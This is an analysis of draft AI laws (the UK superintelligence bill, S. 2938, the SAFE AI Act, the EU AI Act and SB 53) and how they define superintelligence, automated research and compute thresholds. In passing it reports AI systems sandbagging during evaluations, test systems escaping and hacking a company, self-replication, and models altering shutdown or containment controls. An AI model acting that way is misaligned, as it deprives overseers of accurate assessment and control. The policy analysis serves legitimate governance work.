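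The definition also depends on how good the authorities are. The same model may drop out of the definition if the police improve their security, then come back in if a later government cuts the budget. A developer can't easily check where the threshold is, because the intelligence services keep their defences secret. This makes clause 3 harder to apply in advance than a comparison with humans, which a company can test by, for example, hiring some doctors and seeing whether its system beats them.

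### A model that never left the laboratory

In this invented case, a company runs a model for six months on machines with no outside connection. Employees use it to design chips, and nothing goes wrong. Clause 9 makes it an offence to intentionally operate a superintelligent system, so a prosecutor would have to prove that the model met clause 3.

The prosecutor would use training records to prove that the model was an AI system, and would rely on inspectors to prove its capabilities. Clause 25 would let the inspectors test the model without the company watching. Suppose they build copies of a police network and a government office, with volunteers playing the officials. The model breaks into the network, talks volunteers into giving up their passwords and copies itself onto other machines.

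Evaluators already run some tests of this sort. PauseAI UK cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute in which the success rate at self-replication rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. But each test measures a separate skill, and an expert witness would have to persuade the jury that the model could combine these skills in an attack on real institutions.

If the attack had five independent steps and the model succeeded at each 90% of the time, it would complete all five about 59% of the time (0.9^5). Most people would say such a model "can" carry out the attack. At 50% a step, the figure falls to about 3%, and the clause doesn't specify whether that still counts as "can".

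The defence would argue that the copies were easier targets than the originals. To answer that, the prosecutor might need evidence about the government's actual defences, which the government may refuse to disclose.

The defence would also point out that a sealed machine can't damage anyone's security. If "can" refers to the model as the company ran it, the company is acquitted. If it refers to what the model could do once somebody connected it to the internet, the company may be convicted even though it took care not to connect the model. The prosecutor could try a middle course and cite the password test as evidence that the model could have talked an employee into connecting it.

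Poor test results wouldn't prove that the model was harmless. PauseAI UK quotes an update to the *International AI Safety Report* which found that some systems behave strategically during evaluation. But a jury can't convict on the suspicion that a model underperformed on purpose. Inspectors could train it further to bring out hidden abilities, but the defence would argue that the inspectors had built a different system.

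The company's own test reports and internal messages might be more persuasive than anything the inspectors produced. An accident would be even stronger evidence. In his PoliticsHome article, Sobel describes how OpenAI systems under test escaped onto the internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. An incident like that shows what a system has done rather than what it is predicted to do, although breaking into a start-up is much easier than defeating the intelligence services. The laboratory case involves no such incident.

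### Why the bill seldom needs this proof

The bill's structure suggests how ControlAI would answer these objections. Clause 3 states what the law is meant to prevent, and most daily enforcement relies on the precursor rules. Sobel had argued for this combination in a December 2025 LabourList article, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, which proposed making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal and creating a regime to monitor development.

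Clause 13 would require developers to take precautions against improving listed skills such as hacking, and would make it an offence to fail to do so without a reasonable excuse. Clause 14 would ban automated AI research. Even the main ban on development relies on precursors, because clause 7 treats work designed to improve a listed skill as work that facilitates superintelligence. A prosecutor could use training data and emails to prove that the work was designed to do this.

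Clause 29 goes further and would let the Home Secretary order a company to stop work even if it had broken no rule. The Home Secretary would need to reasonably believe that a precursor skill was approaching a level that posed a material risk to national security. In the laboratory case, the Home Secretary could have issued that order after the first alarming test.

This is a good answer for development, but it doesn't help with deployment or operation, because clause 9 has no such shortcut and the prosecutor must still prove that the system is superintelligent.

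Clause 3 also affects the precursor rules, because a skill qualifies only if improvement in it reasonably indicates "proximity to an ASI system". A company would have little chance of challenging the four skills that the bill requires the Home Secretary to list. But if the Home Secretary added long-term planning as a fifth, a company could ask a court to strike it out, and the government would have to explain how it had measured how close a model was to meeting the definition in clause 3.

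## Defining recursive self-improvement and automated AI research

The UK bill would ban automated AI research as well as superintelligence, on the grounds that such research could make superintelligence significantly more likely. Such a ban is hard to draft because every leading AI company already uses AI daily to help build AI. A law against "AI that improves AI", read literally, would forbid this work.

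Software has helped build software for decades. Programmers use the current version of a compiler, a program that turns written code into machine instructions, to build the next version. If the new version produces faster code, it can compile itself and run faster too. This is a kind of recursive self-improvement that nobody wants to ban.

AI systems now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Parekh reported in *AI* (2026) that on 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. This rule suggests that its models would otherwise start that work sooner. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that four months earlier, over 1,000 employees of frontier companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing "automated AI development".

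A workable ban has to distinguish ordinary engineering with AI tools from a process that people no longer direct or that moves too fast for them to follow.

### Four things a drafter could define

"Self-improving AI" most naturally describes a system that changes itself, perhaps by rewriting its own code or updating its own parameters as it runs. The self-modification condition in S. 2938 uses this meaning. A law limited to such systems would not cover a company that has an old model write the training code for a new one, because the old model doesn't change. The law might also cover a phone keyboard that learns its owner's vocabulary.

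A law about systems that build their successors would be closer to Good's "intelligence explosion". The drafter would then have to specify how much help counts as building, because a model that fixed three bugs in the training code and one that designed the whole training method both contributed. "Successor" is also hard to define, because if one company's model discovers a better method and a rival uses it, the improved model belongs to a different family.

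The third possibility is a definition based on the human share of research work. This would cover automated research regardless of what it produced, even a cheaper image generator that doesn't help build a successor. But the share depends on what the law counts. If AI writes 95% of a company's code while people choose every experiment, the human share is 5% by lines of code and 100% by choice of experiments. Such a law would also fail to cover dangerously fast progress by people who direct every stage of the research. MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, restricts some research that people lead.

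Finally, a law could limit the speed of progress, so nobody would have to prove who did the work. Such a law would not cover slow research that no human controls, and it could restrict a company whose human scientists made unusually fast progress.

### Clause 6 of the UK bill

The UK bill regulates the human share of AI research, measured by decisions rather than by hours or lines of code. Clause 6 of ControlAI's May draft defines an "ASI precursor accelerant" as a scientific or technological objective that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or more feasible. The Home Secretary must list automated AI research and development as one. Clause 14 makes it an offence, punishable by up to life imprisonment, to engage intentionally in activities that fall within the description.

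Automated AI research means enabling AI systems that act with "material autonomy" to carry out AI research "to a substantial extent". Clause 6 lists six kinds of work:

- generating or choosing hypotheses, architectures, training methods, evaluation methods or experimental designs;
- designing, building, training, testing or optimising AI systems or their components;
- acquiring or generating data or training signals to improve AI systems;
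- designing or changing feedback, reward or self-correction mechanisms;
- managing or running AI research or engineering workflows from end to end;
- designing, testing or making specialised AI hardware.

The word "including" comes before the list, so other kinds of work can count too. Because the list already covers nearly everything an AI company does, and the draft doesn't define "substantial extent", the scope of the offence depends mainly on material autonomy.

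A system has material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the "objectives, agenda, designs or methods" of the research and no natural person has specified or approved them "in advance of each material stage of direction or design". A coding assistant that carries out a researcher's design does not qualify, because the researcher specified the design. Clause 6 therefore avoids banning present practice, since AI can write all of the code as long as people decide beforehand what it will build and how.

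The clause sets no minimum size for the research it covers. "AI system" has the broad meaning in clause 2, so research on a spam filter is AI research. Someone with a small project could argue that it would not make superintelligence significantly more likely. However, that requirement applies to the general objective, and the bill obliges the Home Secretary to list automated research. A court might conclude that Parliament had already decided that all automated research meets the requirement.

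Clauses 6 and 14 are also mismatched, because clause 6 describes an objective while clause 14 punishes activities. A company that builds research agents for sale clearly has the objective of enabling AI systems to do research, but a customer who runs those agents might argue that the seller did the enabling. The argument would probably fail, because the customer supplies the computing power and data, but wording that covered both "enabling" and "carrying out" research would prevent it.

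The draft also contains two faulty cross-references. Subsection (3) defines material autonomy "for the purposes of subsection (3)", but the term appears in subsection (2). Subsection (5) sets the parliamentary procedure for regulations under "subsection (5)", but the power to make them is in subsection (4). Both references are wrong because paragraph (1)(c), which is a complete sentence, should have been a separate subsection (2). If ControlAI renumbered it, every later subsection would move down by one and both references would be correct. English courts can correct an obvious error in a statute, but they are more reluctant to do so when the statute creates a crime.

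### Four activities under clause 6

The four cases below are invented, but the activities are all common or plausible ones.

A university student runs a hyperparameter search for a model that recognises birdsong. Hyperparameters are settings that a researcher fixes before training, such as how much the model changes after each example. She lists the settings to vary and the range for each, and a program tries 200 combinations overnight, using each result to choose the next. This is optimisation of an AI system, which is one of the listed activities. But the student specified the ranges and the search method in advance, so the program lacks material autonomy and she has committed no offence.

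Suppose she replaces the program with an AI agent and tells it to improve the score by any method. Overnight, the agent replaces her architecture with one it invented, choosing both the design and the method without anyone's approval. Clause 6 now arguably applies to her, and her only defences are that "substantial extent" is vague and that birdsong has nothing to do with superintelligence.

**Synthetic data generation.** A company has a model write a million mathematics problems with solutions, then trains its next model on them. An engineer chooses the topics, the format and the checks for wrong answers. The company is probably outside clause 6, even though nobody reads the problems, because the clause requires approval of objectives, designs and methods rather than of every output. If the model instead diagnoses its successor's weaknesses and decides which data would fix them, it is setting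 the agenda, and someone has to approve that agenda first. This distinction holds even if both approaches improve the next model by the same amount, because material autonomy does not depend on the size of the improvement.

**AI-assisted chip layout.** Software that learned from earlier designs arranges the components of a chip for training AI models. Engineers set targets for power use and wiring, then check the layout before manufacture. Because the software determines the design, under clause 6 a person must have approved it "in advance of each material stage" of design. If producing the layout is itself a stage, the engineers can't comply, because they would have to approve the layout before it exists. If they need only approve it before the next stage, manufacture, their usual check is enough. A court would probably choose the second reading, because under the first nobody could approve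 anything that an AI system designs.

The same software could lay out a phone chip without any approval, unless the phone chip was "primarily intended" for AI.

**An agent team running experiments from start to finish.** A manager tells a group of AI agents to find cheaper ways to train the company's models. The agents propose hypotheses, write the code, run the experiments and decide which results to pursue. This involves most of the listed kinds of work. The manager approves only the goal and the agents choose the methods, so the company is within clause 6.

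| Activity | What people settled in advance | Likely result | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter search | Settings, ranges and search method | Outside clause 6 | An agent that chooses its own designs |
| Synthetic data | Topics, format and checks | Outside | A model that decides which data its successor needs |
| Chip layout | Targets, and the layout before manufacture | Probably outside | Treating the layout as a stage that needs approval beforehand |
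| Agent team | Only the overall goal | Inside | A person's approval before each stage |

### What a signature is worth

Whether the agent team's research is legal can depend on whether the manager clicks "approve". Suppose the agents finish one stage on a Friday afternoon and send her a 40-page plan for the next. She scrolls to the end and clicks the button. A natural person has approved the objectives and methods in advance, so the agents lack material autonomy for that stage and the weekend's research is lawful. If she goes home without approving the plan and the agents carry on, the same experiments could be a crime.

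Under ControlAI's clause 5, "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement doesn't count. Clause 6 has no such words, which is a fault because a judge might infer that any approval is enough.

The May draft also does not require anyone to record approvals. Clause 27 would let the Home Secretary order a company to preserve existing records, but not to create new ones. To establish material autonomy, a prosecutor would have to prove that nobody approved the work, and a manager could say she had approved it orally, even if no record exists.

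A drafter could add a subsection like this:

> A person approves a stage only if that person has the expertise, information and time to understand what the system proposes, has the authority to reject or change it, and records the reasons for the decision in writing before the stage begins. A nominal or perfunctory approval does not count.

The reference to time matters most when agents work quickly. If they send one reviewer 400 proposals in an eight-hour day, the reviewer has 72 seconds for each. An inspector could establish that from the company's logs without judging whether any proposal was wise. "Information" would also have to mean more than a summary written by the agents, because a reviewer who had only that summary would be relying on the system under review.

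"Material stage" also needs a definition, or a company could call six months of experiments one stage and approve them all at the start. The Act could provide that a new stage always begins when the system adopts a new research objective, changes a training method or reward, starts a training run above a stated size, or proposes to use its results in another model.

These changes would slow research down, which supporters of the bill would see as an advantage. They would also make the law stricter as AI improved. Once a system's proposals became too complicated for anybody at the company to understand, no approval would be valid and that research would have to stop. This would be excessive for a reporting duty, but it fits a law meant to prevent research that people can't direct.

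A stricter test creates a risk for junior staff, who may not know that their manager approved a plan without reading it. Clause 22 would treat a person who takes part in a company's offence as having committed it. The defence requires that person to show that they lacked intention, could not reasonably have known, and took all reasonable steps. Engineers would want to see the written reasons before starting work, and this might enforce the clause more effectively than anything else.

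### Khanna's ban on self-improving models

Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would apply to models rather than research. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), it would ban models that recursively self-improve or that independently change their core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. Stan's account comes from CNBC's report of a summary, so the bill itself may define these terms more precisely.

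Without a more precise definition, "recursively self-improve" could cover almost every frontier model or almost none. Suppose model A helps train model B, and B then helps train model C. A broad reading would count this as recursive self-improvement, and the leading companies already work in much this way. A narrow reading would not, because neither A nor B has changed *itself*. Even on the broad reading, a prosecutor might have to wait for C, because "recursively" implies that the gains from one round feed the next, and A's work on B is only one round.

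The second part of the ban is easier to apply. Containment and shutdown controls are software and equipment that an inspector can examine, and logs should record whether a model altered them and whether a person told it to. A change to a model's "core objectives" will be harder to prove. A trained model has no file that lists its objectives, so an expert would have to infer from its behaviour what they were and whether they had changed.

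The words "on their own" do not cover an engineer who accepts a model's suggestion and weakens a shutdown control. Khanna's summary appears to deal with this separately, since Stan reports criminal penalties for employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems. That offence is much easier to define than self-improvement, and a drafter could keep it even if the rest of the bill failed.

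Once the agency existed, a developer could ask it whether an activity was allowed. The question might come up early, because independent auditors would work inside every frontier company and report directly to the agency. But the ban is meant to apply before the safeguards exist, when a developer might have nobody to ask. The meaning of "recursively self-improve" would matter most during that period.

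### Limits on growth in the SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act may not need to define self-improvement. Its sponsors released the discussion draft on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that CAISI could require "meaningful human oversight" and could also make companies set and keep to a maximum pace at which their models gain capabilities, or a ceiling on the inputs used to develop them. A company could comply with these limits without anyone deciding whether its models were improving themselves.

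To limit capability growth, drafters still have to define a scale for measuring it. Suppose CAISI allows ten points of growth a year on some index of test scores, and a company whose best model scores 100 trains one that scores 112. The company has broken the limit, but it couldn't have known the score until it had trained the model. To comply, it would have to test the model often during training and stop early, or aim well below the limit. The index would also have to keep measuring growth as models reached the maximum scores on its tests.

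A limit on inputs is easier to obey because a company knows in advance how many chips it will use. But it is weak against automated research in particular, because training methods that need less computing power are one of the main things such research can produce. If AI agents find a method that needs half as much, the company can do twice as much training under the same limit.

The oversight power comes closest to regulating automated research directly. Requiring "meaningful" oversight would rule out the manager's Friday click, and CAISI could set different levels for different work, such as real review for changes to a reward mechanism and spot checks for bug fixes. The wording also supports Hashim and colleagues' view that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated research, since research with no human involvement can't meet a specified level of meaningful oversight.

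A developer who misjudged such a rule would also face lighter consequences than under the UK bill. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs refers to civil penalties for violations and emergency authority over models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

The weakness is delay. Hashim and colleagues report that the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the Act in mid-2027, a company might have no oversight level to meet until about the end of 2028. Automated research may look quite different by then, and a definition in the statute would already be a year and a half old. CAISI could account for the changes in its rules, but the research would have continued in the meantime.

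### Waiting periods and computing budgets

Limits can also apply to the time between one generation of AI and the next. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes legal "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable. Parekh, citing Reuters, puts the proposed legal wait at 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic adopted for itself. Lifland and colleagues would require a much longer wait, letting companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier.

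The length of the wait limits how often the process can repeat. Ignoring the time it takes to train each model, a 14-day wait allows about 26 rounds a year, a 60-day wait six, a 90-day wait four and a nine-month wait one. If each round made AI research 20% more productive, productivity would rise about 114-fold after 26 rounds (1.2^26), triple after six and double after four. Real rounds would not be so regular, and a longer wait might allow a bigger improvement in each, because the older models would keep working. Still, the example suggests that 14 days is a weak restriction if AI ever becomes able to improve its successors within days.

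A waiting period is easier to apply than a ban on "self-improvement" because training runs have end dates, but it still needs a definition of AI research. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that auditors enforcing a limit on overall risk would have to classify the interactions in which AI is automating AI research. Auditors enforcing a waiting period would have to do the same. Using a new model to handle an AI company's payroll would plainly be allowed, but using it to repair a data-processing script might not be. A drafter could avoid the question by forbidding all internal use during the wait except safety testing. That rule would be broader than necessary, though only for a few weeks or months.

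The waiting period also has to cover other companies' models. Otherwise two developers could each release a model to the public and immediately use the other's for research.

Another proposal by Lifland and colleagues avoids the need for a definition. Companies would have to spend, for example, at least 70% of their computing power on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Nobody can reliably tell safety research from research that makes AI more capable, and companies would have a strong incentive to label capabilities research as safety research. Auditors would therefore check whether a company had published all the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions, rather than try to classify the research. A company could still use that share to make its models more capable, but its competitors would benefit too.

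## Defining by computing power and listed precursors

An auditor can count a company's chips far more easily than judge the purpose of its research, so drafters often rely on a proxy that officials can count or list. The usual proxy is training compute, though the UK bill also relies on a list of skills.

### Three compute clauses

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It covers any "frontier model", which it defines as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model must have broad training data, general output and many possible uses, so the law excludes a weather model trained with that much compute. The Senate bill S. 2938 uses the same compute threshold but doesn't require generality, so the weather model's developer would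 have to join the federal evaluation programme or pay at least $1 million a day.

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25, a tenth of the American one. Above that threshold, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and the developer must assess and reduce "systemic risks". The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus regulation, but the 27 July 2026 text in the European Commission's *Article 51* keeps the original threshold.

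| | SB 53 | EU AI Act | S. 2938 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Over 10^26 | Over 10^25 | Over 10^26 |
| Operations counted | Integer or floating-point | Floating-point | Integer or floating-point |
| Only general models? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Developer's later fine-tuning | Added | Added | Not mentioned |
| Effect of crossing | Conclusive | Rebuttable presumption | Conclusive |
| Models below the line | Outside | Commission can designate them | Outside |

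The verb tense in a definition affects when a law starts to apply. S. 2938 covers a system that "was trained" with enough compute, but its definition of a developer includes someone "taking steps to initiate a training run" of such a system, which doesn't yet exist when the run begins. SB 53 avoids this contradiction by covering a developer who "has used, or intends to use" the required amount of compute.

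In a handbook for the policy group Aspen Digital, Garcia and Tursman point out that companion terms such as "developer" often determine a law's scope. SB 53, for example, has a separate category for "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A ban could not sensibly use that revenue threshold, because a well-funded laboratory may have no revenue.

### Counting operations

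The AI Act, as quoted by Pinsent Masons, defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers. An assignment stores a number without calculating anything, so on a literal reading a developer would have to count every copy a chip makes of such a number.

Nobody counts that way in practice. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offers two formulas. One uses hardware records:

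C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H each chip's peak operations per second and U the average share of that peak in use. Suppose a company has 20,000 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, and runs them at 50% of peak. It would reach 10^25 operations in about 12 days and 10^26 in about 117 days.

The other formula works for many large language models:

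C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model trains on. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^25 operations, which is well over the European threshold and just under the American one.

Chips can do more operations per second if they use shorter, less precise numbers. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. If a law instead weighted operations by the length of the numbers, a developer could halve its official total by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers and still train much the same model. The AI Act measures computation in floating-point operations, so a developer that trained mostly with integers could argue that it had performed few of them. The two American texts avoid this problem by counting both integer and floating-point operations.

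### What goes into the total

Under the Commission's general rule, developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a company generates 100 practice examples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. It can leave out compute used for safety testing and for failed experiments in generating data.

Some of the other exclusions would be risky in a ban. In distillation, a developer uses a large parent model to train a smaller one, and the Commission doesn't require the developer to add the parent's training compute to the smaller model's total. A company could use 10^26 operations to train a parent model that it never sells, then sell a small model that stays under the compute threshold. A ban on development should therefore cover the parent model, whether or not anyone sells it.

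Developers can also leave out compute that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans", such as research that leads to better training methods. If AI agents run the experiments and apply the results themselves, no human has learnt the lesson, so the exclusion arguably doesn't apply. A fully automated laboratory might then have to count much of its research compute. The Commission probably didn't intend this, but a drafter who wanted to restrict automated research could adopt the rule deliberately.

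A clause should also specify whether later training counts. Under SB 53, a developer adds the computing power used for any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification to the original total, so a model first trained with 9 × 10^25 operations exceeds the 10^26 threshold after slightly more than 10^25 further operations. Under S. 2938, a developer could argue that training ended with the original run. Counting later training also makes it harder to avoid the threshold by splitting one run into several.

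The Commission treats changes by another company differently. That company normally takes on a provider's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If a model was trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, a start-up could therefore use almost 10^25 operations to modify it without taking on those duties. This threshold spares most small businesses from paperwork, but it would be far too high for a ban, because much less fine-tuning may be enough to restore a dangerous skill.

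### Who keeps the record

European developers should estimate their total training compute themselves before the main training run, notify the Commission within two weeks if it will exceed 10^25 operations, and otherwise keep monitoring it. The estimate has to be accurate to within 30% in their best judgement, and they must document their method and assumptions.

A developer that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 operations may therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. The EU can tolerate that error because the consequence is a late notice. A criminal ban would have to specify whether guilt depends on the estimate or the true count.

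In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) suggest checking whether different methods of measuring training operations agree, monitoring large computing clusters, and protecting whistleblowers. If chip records imply three times as many operations as a model's size and training data do, the developer may have wasted a lot of computing time or trained a second model.

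The UK bill would require suppliers to keep some of the records. Clause 4 of ControlAI's May draft defines precursor resources as measurable, essential inputs to a process that materially contributes to superintelligence, and requires the Home Secretary to list compute as one. Under clause 12, designated suppliers would have to record who receives the resource, how much and, if known, what it is for. A developer that falsified its own logs would still appear in its supplier's records.

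Clause 4 defines compute as capacity rather than a total number of operations. It covers chips "designed or configured primarily" to accelerate AI work, so it includes gaming cards wired together to train models. But it sets no limit on how long anyone may run the chips. The Home Secretary could see from the register who was able to train a large model, but inspectors would still have to find out who had done so.

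### Conclusive numbers and presumptions

Under SB 53 and S. 2938, a developer that exceeds the computing threshold is covered even if it can prove that its model is weak. The AI Act lets a developer contest the presumption that a model above its threshold has high-impact capabilities. The developer submits test results or forecasts, and the Commission assesses whether they "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Evidence of safeguards doesn't help, because a model with good safeguards still has the capabilities. The developer's duties continue while the Commission decides.

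The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, so a model that would have been at the frontier two years earlier may now avoid designation. The Commission can also designate a model below the presumption's threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* lists the criteria for this decision, which include the number of parameters and the quality or size of the data set.

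The UK bill uses presumptions to prove recklessness but words them inconsistently. Under clause 8(2), a court presumes a substantial risk of developing superintelligence if the defendant's work is materially connected with a material improvement in a listed skill. The clause doesn't mention rebuttal. Clause 8(3), on failure to take the required precautions, applies only "in the absence of evidence to the contrary". A court could infer from the difference that the presumption in 8(2) is conclusive. The drafter should state in each subsection whether the defendant can rebut the presumption.

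A compute clause for a licensing law might read:

> (1) "Training compute" means all integer and floating-point operations, at any precision, used to train or modify a model or to generate non-public training data for it, whoever performs them.
>
> (2) A developer must estimate a model's training compute before training begins, update the estimate every month and keep the supporting records for ten years.
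>
> (3) A model whose training compute exceeds 10^26 operations is a covered model unless the agency has accepted, before training passes that figure, that the model will not have the capabilities listed in the Schedule.

Subsection (3) requires the developer to settle the question before crossing the threshold, so it never has to act on a guess about what the agency will decide afterwards. The words "whoever performs them" would make a small company that slightly modified a huge model responsible for a covered model. That result might suit a licensing law, but a reporting law could soften it with a provision like the EU's one-third rule.

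### The four listed skills

Clause 5 of the UK bill requires the Home Secretary to list four precursor skills: cyberattack, manipulation, acquiring money and developing high-risk technology. A system counts as having a skill only if it can use it "independently", without meaningful human control over the important steps.

These skills are easier to test than superintelligence because the tests don't require a contest with the British state. To test cyberattack, an evaluator can have a model attack a practice network and record whether it gets in. The precaution rules in clause 13 also depend on how much a skill improves rather than on its absolute level. An improvement is "material" if a qualified expert would consider it a meaningful increase in the skill. If the old version of a model broke into 12 of 100 practice networks and the new version breaks into 31, an expert can judge whether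 the improvement is material without knowing how far either version is from superintelligence.

Manipulation is harder to test. The bill defines it as persuading or deceiving people into acts that would foreseeably cause serious harm or would materially endanger public safety, public health or national security. No responsible evaluator would try that on volunteers. An evaluator could test whether the model can persuade people to do something harmless, such as giving up a fake password, but the defence would argue that someone who does that wouldn't necessarily agree to hurt anybody.

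The lists also cover much ordinary work. The bill defines acquiring money as being able to obtain or control enough to buy "infrastructure, services, personnel or other resources", and sets no minimum sum. A program that earns £20 from online sales could qualify, because that is enough to rent a server for an afternoon. High-risk technology includes "vehicles" capable of causing physical harm, and the skill covers procuring them as well as designing them. An AI purchasing agent that can order a forklift without supervision therefore arguably qualifies. The definition also requires a "substantial risk", and the bill gives vehicles as an example of technology that presents one, though the agent's owner would dispute that a forklift does.

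Clause 5 causes the most serious problem for defensive security research. A company might train a model to break into its clients' networks, with their permission, so that they can fix weaknesses before criminals find them. The permission makes each test lawful, but clause 5 depends on whether the model could gain unauthorised access, and a model that can break in with permission can usually do so without it. Keeping an employee in charge of every test wouldn't help, because the clause concerns what the model could do alone.

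The company's work is therefore "designed to produce a material improvement" in a listed skill, which clause 7 treats as facilitating superintelligence. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment, and clause 7(3) rules out the defence that the work was meant to be beneficial. The precautions for the lesser offence, under clause 13, have to be proportionate to the risk, but clause 7 has no similar limit despite its heavier penalty.

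A drafter could set a minimum sum for acquiring money, remove vehicles that aren't weapons from the list, and license security companies to improve a model's hacking skills for clients who consent. The licence should limit who can use the resulting model. Otherwise, any AI company could continue its hacking research by calling it defensive.

### How the number drifts

A compute threshold can become too broad and too narrow at the same time. As chips get cheaper, a growing number of ordinary models exceed it. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's threshold within months. According to MLex, France and Germany had already pushed to raise it to reduce the burden on their own companies.

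Better training methods create the opposite problem. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a system that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, far below the American threshold. Key-length limits in encryption law also fell behind the technology. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies or models behind the frontier may one day pose "significant catastrophic risk" and require another law.

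Raising the threshold would address the problem of cheap chips but widen the gap left by better methods, while lowering it would do the reverse. A functional definition doesn't drift this way, but a compute clause is much cheaper to enforce because it needs chip records rather than expert witnesses.

### Layered definitions

A layered law applies a compute threshold first and a functional test second. The AI Act works roughly this way, because crossing the compute threshold triggers a notice to the Commission, which can then consider the model's capabilities. S. 2938 has the first layer but not much of the second, because its evaluations would inform Congress but not stop the developer.

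A drafter can set a compute threshold low if crossing it leads only to an examination. Suppose a legislature believes that systems trained with 10^26 operations could be dangerous today. A threshold of 10^25 would still catch an equivalent system after training methods became ten times more efficient, which would take a little over three years if efficiency doubled annually. MIRI's draft treaty leaves less room for a low threshold because it caps training compute outright.

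The drafter also has to decide whether training can continue during the examination. The AI Act allows this, which is reasonable for a law about managing risk. Under a law meant to prevent superintelligence, the same rule might let the developer finish building the system before the agency decided. The law could instead make it an offence to train past the trigger without approval. The agency would then judge whether the system was too dangerous before any trial, and a prosecutor would have to prove only the operation count and the missing approval.

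## Systems split up or joined together to escape a definition

Counting the operations that went into a model requires first deciding where the model begins and ends. Every definition applies to a unit, such as a model, a system, a training run, a cluster of chips or a company. A developer can sometimes escape a definition by changing the unit without changing the technology. It might split one large project into several small ones, or join several lawful models into a system with capabilities that none of them has alone.

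### What counts as one system

S. 2938, the U.S. Senate bill, defines an AI system as "a particular model, program, or tool". A company with four models therefore has four systems, and the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations applies to each one separately. Software that coordinates several models is itself a program, which helps an enforcer somewhat. But the threshold is measured in operations used to train the system, and a coordinating program written by hand isn't trained. The government would have to argue that training the models inside it also counts.

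The bill's definition of superintelligence is looser. It refers to "artificial intelligence", which the bill defines as a technology, so it might cover a group of connected models. Covering such a group would not add to any developer's duties, however.

Clause 2 of the UK bill refers only to "a system". In ordinary English a system can be a set of connected parts, so three models under one coordinating program could well be one system. The clause doesn't specify how closely the parts must be connected. They might be models that exchange thousands of messages a minute, or two chatbots with a person copying an answer from one into the other.

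ControlAI evidently foresaw the problem. Clause 35 of its May draft requires an annual report on international risks that covers the "emergence, aggregation or coalescence of capabilities" that could bring a precursor skill to a dangerous level. Those words appear only in the reporting duty. A defendant could argue that the drafters knew how to mention aggregation and chose to leave it out of the offences. Adding "or a combination of AI systems working together" to clause 3 would answer that argument.

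The summary from Sanders and Casar inconsistently applies its human-performance test to "an artificial intelligence system" and its disempowerment test to "AI systems". A prosecutor could use the plural to add several systems' abilities together under the disempowerment test, but not under the human-performance test. The usual rule that the singular includes the plural may not help with the human-performance test, because it lets a prosecutor charge a company with building two superintelligences, which is different from counting two lesser systems as one.

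### One project in four parts

Suppose a company wants to use 3 × 10^26 operations on a project, three times the threshold in S. 2938, and divides the work into four runs of 7.5 × 10^25, each below the threshold. If the runs produce four unrelated models, the law has arguably worked, because the company doesn't have the model it wanted. The split evades the law only if all four runs contribute to one product.

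The simplest way to arrange that is to do the runs in sequence. The company saves the model after each run, gives it a new name and continues training. The fourth model contains the results of all 3 × 10^26 operations. Those operations would all count under California's SB 53, but they might not all count under S. 2938.

The company could also use three of the models to train the fourth. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) examines distillation and similar techniques, including kickstarting, in which an older model guides the training of a new one; reincarnation, in which a new model reuses what an earlier one learned; and model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model instead of starting again. A law can cover all of these by counting every operation that contributes to the final model, including those used to train earlier models.

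That rule fails if the four models stay separate. The company could train one for coding, one for chemistry, one for persuasion and one for planning, then add a small router that sends each question to the right model. No operation contributes to more than one model, so each model's total stays at 7.5 × 10^25 operations. To cover this arrangement, the law would have to add up the training compute of all the models that a developer designed to work together. But it would also cover an ordinary assistant that uses separate models for speech, images and text, which would be too broad for a criminal ban.

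The same paper discusses a loophole that counting the computing power used in training cannot close. A developer can give a model much more computing power after training, when people use it, for example by letting it make many attempts at each problem.

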